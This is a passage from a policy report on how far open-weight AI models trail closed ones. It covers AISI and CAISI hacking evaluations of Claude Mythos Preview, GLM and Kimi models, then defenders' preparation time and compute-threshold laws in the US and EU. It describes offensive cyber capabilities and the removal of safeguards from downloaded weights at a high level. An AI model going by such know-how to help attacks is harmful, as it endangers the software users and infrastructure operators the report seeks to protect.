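Results since May suggest a shorter lag, at least on widely used indices. Raschka puts the lag at 130 days for R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute also measured a shorter lag in hacking than in 2025. In July, scaling01 suspected that K3 looked close only because American companies were holding back stronger models, and expected Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 to make the gap obvious. K3.1 Pro then matched Fable 5.1 on the Progress Index after 64 days.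 The growth in the lag that the 17-benchmark analysis found has probably not continued, but nobody has yet repeated its private tests on the models released since.

Forecasts that open models will soon catch up deserve more doubt. Mozilla estimated from METR's data that the length of task open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Trend lines by scaling01 show Chinese models overtaking American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027, but never on the ECI.

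### How a constant lag can hide a growing gap

How large a score gap goes with a given lag depends on how fast closed models improve. If the lag is L years and the closed frontier gains r points a year, then:

score gap ≈ r × L

Suppose the lag, L, is four months. By scaling01's estimates, OpenAI's models gained 14.3 ECI points a year and Anthropic's gained 25. The open model would be 4.8 points behind at OpenAI's rate and 8.3 points behind at Anthropic's. If the frontier sped up from OpenAI's rate to Anthropic's, the score gap would grow by almost three-quarters while the lag stayed the same.

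METR's measure makes the difference easier to picture. If the length of task that closed models can complete doubles every d months, and open models are L months behind, closed models can handle tasks longer by this factor:

ratio = 2^(L / d)

Mozilla estimates that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months, and that the length of tasks closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, the best closed model can complete tasks 2^(4.4 / 5.5), or 1.74, times as long as the best open one can. When the closed model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person 12 hours, the open model does so on tasks of about seven hours. If task length instead doubled every four months, the same lag would give a ratio of 2.14, and the open model would succeed half the time on tasks of 5.6 hours.

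Open models caught up faster in the agent period than in the reasoning period, taking 4.8 months instead of 8.5, but closed developers released more leading models in the meantime. Cloutier and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic released a leading model every 120 days on average in the reasoning period and every 51 days in the agent period. The lag therefore spanned about two such releases in the reasoning period and almost three in the agent period.

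When progress speeds up but the lag stays constant, defenders with access to the best closed models have a larger advantage over attackers using the best open ones. But every few months a larger jump in ability also becomes available for download, and defenders have no more time than before to prepare for it.

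## Claude Mythos Preview and GLM: the lag in hacking ability

Defenders can use the lag most directly in cybersecurity. A model that finds a flaw in a program helps the program's owner fix it. Once users have installed the fix, an attacker who downloads an equally good model can no longer exploit that flaw. In April 2026 Anthropic tried to use the lag this way by giving a new model to defenders before anyone else.

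### Restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, that would use the model to look for weaknesses in their own systems. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

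Anthropic said Claude Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

Anthropic restricted access to give the partners time to fix such flaws before other people had a similar model, which it expected to happen soon. But it wrote that defending the world's software "might take years", while AI would advance substantially within months. The restriction also gave Anthropic time to develop safeguards, which it planned to test first on a less dangerous model.

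The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level tasks. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reported that a newer version of the model completed it in 6 of 10.

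Some people suspected that Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos Preview's hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates two skills an attacker needs, finding a flaw and developing an exploit that takes advantage of it. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was a large advance in developing exploits. On an index of about 15 tests, most of which measure this skill, the model was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months.

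The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Twenty-one large organizations disclosed 142% more serious flaws in April than the 2025 average, and 262% more in May, but spending on the search also rose sharply. In curl, a heavily checked program that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Defenders could therefore do part of this work with weaker models.

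Anthropic could restrict only its own model. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public with safeguards 16 days later. GPT-5.5 was about as good at hacking as an early version of Mythos Preview.

### GLM-5.2: four months behind, or almost seven

In July, AISI published its first estimate of how far open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which was the strongest open-weight model at the time of testing.

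AISI gave the models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The easiest need some technical background, and the hardest usually need ten years of experience in security. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

Next, AISI ran the models on simulated networks, where they had to plan and carry out a long attack by themselves. One network, "The Last Ones," has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier in hacking.

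AISI concluded that open models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. It considers the network result weaker evidence, because it has only a few such simulations. A model may also get stuck because it loses track of a long plan rather than because it lacks hacking skill.

The open models were much cheaper. One attempt at the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 on short tasks that both models always solved.

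Price matters because models do better when they can use more tokens. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* describes a Lyptus Research study in which raising GPT-5.3-Codex's limit from two million tokens to ten million let it handle tasks that take a person 10.5 hours, up from 3.1 hours. Comparing models at equal token counts may therefore understate what an attacker on a fixed budget can do with a cheap model.

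AISI's test networks are easier targets than well-defended real ones. They have no staff watching for intruders, and a model isn't penalized for setting off an alarm. But AISI didn't tune its setup for the open models, so it probably underestimated their ability slightly.

### Estimates from other testers

Other testers got similar figures:

| Tester | Open-weight model | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
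| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Several cyber benchmarks combined | About 4 months |
| Lyptus Research | Open models in general | Length of tasks | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber version of the ECI | 6 to 7 months |

The last estimate comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Epoch AI published in October. Barry and AISI used different tests, so the later estimate doesn't mean that the lag had grown.

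It is also unclear whether open models are further behind in hacking than in general. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model level with Opus 4.6, from February, in hacking and with GPT-5.2, from December, overall, which implies a shorter lag in hacking. Epoch AI's figures suggest a longer one, since its average lag for general ability in early 2026 was four months. A government that cares about hacking should use the cyber estimates, and plan for the shorter ones if being late would do serious harm.

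### Has an open-weight model matched Mythos Preview?

AISI cautioned against using its estimated lag of four to seven months to predict when open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. GLM-5.2 had only caught up with models from before that jump.

Kimi K3 came closer. UK AISI and CAISI tested it together in July, before Moonshot published the weights. The table combines their results with those of the earlier reports. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in developing exploits for known flaws, and CTF-Archive consists of hacking puzzles:

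| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21% to 24% | 32% | 57% |
| CTF-Archive | 39% | No result | 66% |
| "The Last Ones", average steps out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 22 (first version tested) |

K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, and no model before Mythos Preview had completed it at all. With only ten attempts each, the difference between one success and three could be chance, but K3 was also well behind on the other measures. It never achieved the most serious outcome on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the best models achieved it on an average of 20. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found K3 substantially more reliable than GLM-5.2 over long sessions.

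Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, after training it specifically to find flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But Mythos Preview had already come close to the maximum score, so this test can't show whether GLM-5.3 has caught up with it. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 trailed both closed models in Z.ai's own comparison. Epoch AI's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag also places GLM-5.3 below Mythos Preview if the lag is counted back from GLM-5.3's release, to January or February.

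Kimi K3.1 Pro is harder to judge because all the independent results above predate it. It did far better than K3 on Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws, but that score can't be compared with Mythos Preview's 57% on ExploitBench.

Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro 211 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If K3.1 Pro is as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, the lag was almost seven months. If it isn't, the lag had reached almost eight months by December 3 and was still growing.

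A longer lag would not be surprising. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, closed models would normally have reached its level around November 2026. Open models trailing that trend by four to seven months would get there between March and June 2027. K3.1 Pro's improvement over K3 suggests that they could get there sooner.

However, an open model can cause problems without matching Mythos Preview. In October, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could exploit flaws in widely used software after the developer had published a fix but before users had received the update. Finding and fixing a flaw is therefore not enough to protect users if the update takes weeks to reach them.

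### Preparation time and the adaptation buffer

AISI calls the period between a closed model gaining a capability and an open-weight model matching it "preparation time". The idea, which is older than Mythos Preview, is that defenders with access to the best closed models can act before others get the same abilities without the same safeguards.

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) distinguish between controlling a capability and adapting to it. Controls affect which capabilities developers create and who can use them. Adaptation means trying to reduce the harm from a capability on the assumption that it will spread. Like Kapoor and Narayanan, they expect cheaper training to make controls less practical, and they add that controls block beneficial uses.

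They divide adaptation according to when it takes effect. For an attack on a power grid, it might include:

- Avoidance, which makes an attack less likely. Countries could cooperate to track down and prosecute attackers.
- Defense, which makes an attack less likely to succeed. Operators could use AI to find and fix flaws.
- Remedy, which limits the damage afterwards. Hospitals could have backup power, and cities could practice restarting the grid.

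Bernardi and colleagues also suggested that defenders use the lag to find and fix flaws with frontier models before widely available models can exploit them. They recommended that companies release their strongest models in stages to allow time for this. Project Glasswing followed much the same plan two years later.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Toner proposed the term "adaptation buffer" for a similar period. She accepts that AI may soon help people carry out catastrophic attacks, but thinks a permanent effort to stop such models from spreading would fail, because a government would have to watch more and more people as training became cheaper. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year, until anyone with a large plot of land is a suspect.

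Her buffer begins when experts can clearly foresee a capability, which may be before any model has it:

buffer = warning before the closed model + lag

With a three-month warning and a seven-month lag, defenders would have ten months to prepare. Governments can therefore give defenders more time by forecasting better as well as by delaying open releases. Toner supports modest delays for this reason.

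She admits that the strategy could fail. The buffer may be too short, or operators of critical infrastructure may find it too hard to change how they work. Someone could also discover a technique that suddenly makes models people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer.

### What defenders can finish in four, seven and twelve months

Few defenders get to use the whole lag. They have to wait for access to the closed model, and after they fix a flaw, the update has to reach users:

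usable time = lag − wait for access − time to deliver the update

Anthropic began extending access to about 150 more organizations on June 2, eight weeks after the first announcement (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). If the lag is seven months and delivering updates takes one month, an organization that got access that day would have had about four months to find and fix flaws. On October 6, Anthropic opened an expanded program to security professionals who qualify. Someone who joined then would have had about a month before the seven-month mark, which would leave time to deliver updates but not to find and fix flaws first.

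Finding flaws is the fast part. The first 50 or so partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said frontier models had done a year's worth of penetration testing (authorized attempts to break into a system) in less than three weeks.

Fixing them takes longer. Ten thousand flaws among 50 partners is 200 each on average. A partner that fixes ten a week would need 20 weeks, or more than four and a half months, even if it found no new ones. These estimates for longer periods are rough:

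| Lag | What defenders could probably finish | What they probably couldn't |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Scan major programs, fix the worst flaws in software that updates automatically, install overdue updates | Fix everything the scans find, or help most small software projects |
| 7 months | Scan the software of a few hundred organizations, make AI checks a routine part of development, practice recovering from an attack | Retrain the staff of most infrastructure operators, or update equipment that must run without interruption |
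| 12 months | Train many of those operators, test backups, isolate the most exposed old systems | Replace old systems in most hospitals and utilities, or set up effective international enforcement |

Apple and Google can do a lot in four months, while a hospital with outdated equipment may not be ready after twelve. The difference between a four-month and a seven-month lag matters most to organizations in between, such as smaller software companies with competent staff. Better backups and a practiced recovery plan would probably help the hospital more than a slightly longer lag.

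AISI mostly advises organizations to take basic measures: installing updates, controlling who has access, configuring systems securely and keeping good logs. Organizations can do all of this now, without access to Mythos Preview.

### Open weights as a tool for defenders

Open-weight models also help defenders. Axios reports that Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models after safeguards on leading American models stopped them from helping. A company that runs an open model itself doesn't have to send its code to an outside provider or worry that the developer will withdraw the model.

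*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports Moonshot's argument that open weights let more organizations check their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and it offers to scan open-source projects. These projects could benefit from a cheap model even if it is six months behind the closed frontier, since older models were already good at finding flaws.

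But attackers get the same model and can remove its safeguards. Even with the original safeguards in place, GLM-5.2 refused none of ten exploit-development tasks in CAISI's tests, though it refused most openly malicious requests. The security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI replies that attackers adapt faster, because a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Epoch AI's finding about delayed updates supports Papadatos. Hugging Face's experience supports Delangue, but the company has far more technical skill than a typical hospital.

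Closed developers can weaken the case for open weights by giving vetted defenders versions of their models that refuse less, as Anthropic's October program does. This doesn't help defenders who can't qualify or whom an American company won't serve. Open weights may be their only option. A release does the least damage if the most important software has already been patched.

That is a reason to delay the release of weights by months. Z.ai announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks and give selected security partners access in the meantime. Two weeks is enough to test the model's safeguards and warn a few companies, but not to repair much software.

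Moonshot instead limited what K3.1 Pro learned about hacking, saying it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That aim is a weak limit, because the frontier includes closed models that only vetted users can access without the usual safeguards. Anthropic has since developed Mythos 5 and 5.1, so Moonshot could publish a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview and still meet that aim.

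## Duties triggered by training compute in the United States and Europe

A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before it starts training a model, but nobody knows how dangerous the model will be until it exists. Several governments have therefore used a compute threshold to decide which models carry extra duties. One of the 2023 licensing proposals suggested 10^26 FLOP, and President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the same number in October 2023. California's legislature also used it in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and in SB 53, which he signed in 2025. The threshold in the European Union's AI Act is 10^25 FLOP, a tenth as high.

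| | Threshold | Main duties | Open-weight models | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences) | Report training plans, security and test results to the government | Same reports; a consultation on further rules | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| SB 1047 | 10^26 FLOP and a cost above $100 million | Test, hire auditors, be able to shut down, don't release at unreasonable risk | Same duties, but shutdown only of copies the developer controls | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
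| SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish safety plans and risk assessments, report incidents | Same duties; no shutdown | Took effect in January 2026 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP, or a decision by the European Commission | Test, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | Exempt from some paperwork below the threshold | Duties began in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 |

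None of the four requires a license.

### What each rule asks for

The federal government used Executive Order 14110 mainly to find out what companies were building. The order (Federal Register, 2023) required developers above the threshold to report their training plans, who held the model's weights, how they protected those weights, and how the model performed in safety tests. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second had to report the clusters. Reaching that speed would take about 320,000 A100 chips, the type Meta used to train OPT-175B. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days.

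The order put no limits on publishing weights. Biden asked the Commerce Department to consult the public and report back, and in July 2024 one of its agencies, the NTIA (2024), recommended monitoring open models without restricting the ones then available. NTIA's *Recommendations* call the lag the "policymaking runway" but don't assume a particular length. The agency wanted the government to measure it, because restrictions work best before a capability appears in an open-weight model. But President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*).

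SB 53 is a disclosure law. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the text, defines deployment to include making a model available for copying or modification, so publishing weights counts. Every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP must publish basic facts about each new model and report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. Only these larger developers face fines, which can reach $1 million per violation.

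In December 2025 Trump issued an executive order that criticized state AI laws as a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" (Federal Register, 2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, but SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, EU law requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and summarize the training data. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model adversarially, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

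The European Commission's *Article 53* exempts open-source models from the documentation duties if their license allows anyone to use, modify and share them. A research-only license like LLaMA's would not qualify. Models with systemic risk lose the exemption, so an open-weight developer above the threshold has the same duties as a closed one. All developers must have a copyright policy and a data summary, whether or not their models are exempt from the documentation duties.

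The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) said that "a handful of companies" developed models with systemic risk, but that this could change. The number has since grown, and Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP includes a dozen developers. The EU's rules never depended on those developers keeping their weights closed, or on open-weight models being released later than closed ones.

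### SB 1047 and the shutdown clause

An open-weight developer can test a model, document it and report on it as well as a closed developer can, because it does most of this work before release. Duties that continue after release are harder:

| Duty | What an open-weight developer can do after release |
|---|---|
| Report incidents | Report the ones it hears about |
| Monitor misuse | Watch its own service, but not other people's copies |
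| Update the safeguards | Publish a new version, which users can ignore |
| Shut the model down | Turn off its own copies |
| Withdraw the model | Remove the official download |

Opponents of SB 1047 argued that its shutdown duty would in effect ban open weights, because developers cannot shut down copies on other people's computers. Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, wrote to legislators that the bill would "jeopardize open-source models relied on by startups and small businesses", the European Audiovisual Observatory reported.

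The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) answered the objection about shutdown by defining a "full shutdown" as stopping the training of a model and stopping the operation of any copies or modified versions "controlled by a developer". Suppose a company spends $150 million training a model above the threshold and publishes the weights. Somebody downloads them, removes the safeguards for a few thousand dollars, and uses the model to attack a power grid. Under the bill's definition, the company must be able to turn off its own servers but doesn't have to stop the attacker's copy.

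But the company could still have violated the bill's ban on releasing a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it or a modified version would cause critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack costing $500 million. Before training, the developer had to plan tests for what people could do by modifying the model, including removing its safeguards. A closed developer could have argued that filters and account bans made a dangerous ability acceptable, but an open-weight developer would have had to show that the model was safe enough without them. The bill could therefore have allowed a developer to offer a model with that ability through an API but not to publish its weights.

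The critics were right that SB 1047 would have been harder on open models than on closed ones, but mainly because of this risk test. Whether that is a fault depends on the model. If a model could help a small group take down a power grid, releasing its weights would be riskier than keeping them closed, and the stricter treatment would reflect that.

The bill also specified when responsibility passed to someone else. A person who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost above $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model. Removing safeguards takes far less compute and money, so the original company would have remained responsible for the copies most likely to cause harm. The bill's wording on cheaply modified copies is awkward, but it was evidently meant to have this effect.

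Developers had to keep their safety protocols and test results for as long as a model was available to the public, plus five years. The developer of a closed model can start those five years by withdrawing it, but published weights may stay available indefinitely, so the duty to keep these records might never have ended for an open-weight model.

Cloud companies would also have had a shutdown duty. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the company would have had to check the customer's identity and be able to shut off the machines, including any running a downloaded model. This would have covered some copies outside the developer's control, but not one that an attacker ran on a few dozen chips.

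SB 53 has no shutdown duty, no ban on risky releases and no required audits. The framework it requires from developers has to cover security only for "unreleased" weights. An open-weight developer can meet these requirements, but the law also does much less to prevent a dangerous release.

The EU falls in between. The Commission can require a provider to withdraw or recall a model, which works when the model is served through an API but not once its weights have been downloaded. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice takes account of this problem. Özcan and colleagues report that it steers open-weight developers toward safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that build on their models.

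### What the thresholds would have caught

Most of the open-weight models that mattered were below 10^26 FLOP, and several were also below 10^25:

| Model | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Closed | 2.1 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Open | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek V3 | Open | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| DeepSeek R1 | Open | 4 × 10^24 | No | No |
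| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 5.8 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Grok-3 | Closed | 4.6 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

R1 is the clearest example of the problem. The EU's presumption would probably apply to OpenAI's o1, its closed rival, but not to R1, even though anyone could download and modify R1.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model in November 2026, is probably above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. It uses about 104 billion weights for each token, so by the usual approximation its training would reach that threshold after 16 trillion tokens, about as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Reaching California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP would take 160 trillion tokens, so California's law doesn't apply to the model unless Moonshot used far more data than usual or a lot of reinforcement learning.

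Most closed models have also fallen below the higher threshold. Epoch AI had compute estimates for 25 of the 33 models on its mid-2025 list, and only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 were above 10^26 operations. It labeled the Opus 4 figure speculative. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10^26 operations to train. He added that public estimates had typically been too high.

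If Anthropic counts operations the way SB 53 does, the law does not require it to publish transparency reports for those models. It publishes detailed reports anyway, but many of the reports that the law was meant to make compulsory are now voluntary.

SB 1047's $100 million minimum would also have exempted more training runs above 10^26 operations as computing became cheaper. At DeepSeek's cost for V3's main training run, 10^26 operations would cost about $160 million, so the bill's compute and cost thresholds were roughly equivalent in 2024. But the number of operations a dollar buys doubles about every two years. Two years later, the same run would cost about $80 million and fall outside the law, even though it still met the compute threshold. The bill let a state agency change the compute threshold from 2027, but the dollar minimum would be adjusted only for inflation.

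An earlier version of the bill might have worked better for efficient models. The California Senate Judiciary Committee described a definition that had a 10^26 FLOP threshold and a second test for models that developers could reasonably expect to perform about as well. The legislature later dropped the second test. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) reports that Newsom vetoed the bill over concerns about which models it covered. He argued that smaller, specialized models could be just as dangerous as the expensive ones.

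SB 1047's definition of harm had a subtler gap. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could get from sources other than a covered model, and an open-weight model below the threshold would have been such a source. Once an efficient model like R1 could explain something dangerous, a larger company might have argued that harm from its own model's explanation no longer counted. SB 53 closes this gap by excluding information only if it is available from a source other than a foundation model, whatever the model's size.

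### The case for a first filter

NTIA described a compute threshold as a rough first step for finding models that deserve a closer look, to be followed by tests of what they can do. It expected any threshold to become outdated. Its example was Meta's 8-billion-weight Llama 3, which came out within a year of the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 and beat it on several benchmarks.

Compute is a practical first test because a developer can calculate it before training, and a university or small start-up can tell at once that the rule doesn't cover it. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to consider these points, and whether outsiders can check the result, when it reviews the law's definitions each year.

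Outsiders often can't tell how much compute was used to train a model. Epoch AI's estimates from benchmark scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 72 billion weights, the method gives 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold of 10^25, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. A regulator therefore depends on the developer's own numbers or on inspections.

The EU's law fits the idea of a first filter best, because it allows for capable models that fall below the compute threshold and less capable ones that exceed it. Under *Article 51*, the European Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if it is as capable as the most advanced models, and a developer above the threshold can argue that its model isn't. California has no such second step. Its Department of Technology can only recommend changes, and a model below 10^26 FLOP stays outside the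 law until the legislature acts.

Designation works much better for closed models than for open ones, though. A developer below the threshold doesn't have to notify the Commission, so the Commission would have learned about R1 only when it was released publicly on January 20, 2025. With a closed model, the Commission could still have ordered tests and restricted access until the developer fixed the problem, but R1's weights were already public.

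Lowering the threshold would catch more models in advance, but keeping up with algorithmic efficiency would require very large cuts. At the sixfold yearly improvement estimated by Ho and colleagues, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in late 2023 would need only this much three years later:

10^26 / 6^3 ≈ 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP

That is barely more compute than GPT-3's training used in 2020, so a threshold at that level would cover very many ordinary models. The EU has to update its threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", but it was still 10^25 in late July 2026.

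### Rules based on capability or company size

Trump's Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, selects models by capability instead of training compute. NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability had alarmed some federal officials. Under the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Their developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, down from 90 days in an earlier draft.

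This approach catches efficient models regardless of their training compute, and because the questions are secret, developers can't easily train models to pass or fail them. But the test covers only hacking, and a developer can't find out whether its model qualifies without involving the government. The program is also voluntary, and the order says that it doesn't authorize mandatory licensing or approval. An open-weight developer could take part before publishing its weights, but Moonshot and Z.ai are unlikely to hand unreleased models to the NSA.

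Another option is to regulate companies instead of individual models. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) discussed this a month after R1, because better algorithms, distillation and reinforcement learning were making training compute a poorer guide to capability. Kaplan's statement that compute is perhaps the most important resource for AI research strengthens the case, since a company can use an enormous amount of compute on experiments without any one model reaching 10^26 FLOP.

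SB 53's revenue test adds duties only for companies that have trained a model above the compute threshold. A rule based on company size alone would be easy to check and would cover every strong Claude model, however efficiently Anthropic had trained it. But it could miss a start-up that trains a strong model with investors' money before it has much revenue. SB 53 partly addresses this by counting the revenue of affiliated companies, which would probably include the hedge fund behind DeepSeek.

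The best combination is probably a size test to decide which companies must report their work to regulators and a capability test to decide what they must do about a particular model. Compute is still useful for finding developers that regulators haven't heard of, but none of these methods works for developers the law can't reach.

### Foreign developers and downloaded copies

On paper, the EU's rules apply to Moonshot or DeepSeek as they do to a company in Paris. The Commission treats offering a model as a free download as placing it on the European market, and foreign developers generally need a representative in the EU. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

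Collecting fines is harder, because a laboratory that only posts its weights online may have no European staff, assets or customers. Alibaba does have business in Europe to protect, since it sells cloud services there. *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, reports that Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen models into its industrial software. The Commission also has few people to enforce the rules, with 36 in the unit that evaluates models, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

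Open weights make part of this easier, because the Commission can download a model and test it without the developer's permission. It can then warn European users or ask hosting sites to remove the files. NTIA suggested that the US government could require hosting platforms to keep restricted weights off their sites, but warned that such restrictions depend heavily on other countries agreeing.

Duties on local companies apply more widely. The AI Act exempts many open-source systems, but Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* explains that the exemption doesn't cover prohibited uses, high-risk systems or the transparency rules. A European company that offers a chatbot based on Qwen must therefore tell users that they are talking to an AI, regardless of what Alibaba does.

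That company usually doesn't take over the original developer's duty to assess the model. The Commission treats somebody who modifies a model as its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For DeepSeek V3, a third of the main training run would cost about $1.8 million, far more than ordinary fine-tuning. Even then, the new provider has to document only its own changes. If a foreign developer ignores the EU, there may be nobody in Europe who has to test the model for catastrophic risks.

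American rules had even less effect abroad. Executive Order 14110 called for rules requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained very large models. DeepSeek trained V3 on its own chips, with about 3% of the compute in the order's interim threshold, and either fact would have put it outside those rules. SB 53 doesn't limit its duties to American developers, but to enforce them against a foreign developer, California's attorney general would have to sue a company that may have no assets in the state to seize.

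### Company frameworks that depend on rivals

Many leading developers have also made their own safety commitments. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes frameworks in which a company names in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risks without sufficient safeguards. Some of these frameworks allow the company to relax its safeguards if a competitor doesn't have them.

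OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 said that the company might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risk had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024 similarly said that the company might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

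The argument for these clauses is that safeguards on one model achieve little if attackers can use another that is just as good. The safeguards would mainly inconvenience honest customers, and the company that applied them would lose business to less careful competitors. An open-weight model is the most obvious alternative for attackers, because users can remove any safeguards the developer included.

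Whether an open model counts as comparable to a closed one depends heavily on the test. Kimi K3.1 Pro was close to the best closed models on the Progress Index but far behind them on Amazon's private software tasks. A company that wanted to relax its safeguards could cite the index, while its critics could cite the private tests. The larger open models are also expensive to run, so a closed model without safeguards would give many more people access to the same ability. A matching score on a general index is therefore a poor reason to remove protections against hacking or biological weapons. Independent tests of the specific danger would be a much better basis for that decision.

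SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, but a company that used a clause already in its framework would probably still be following the framework. A company without such a clause could add one, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

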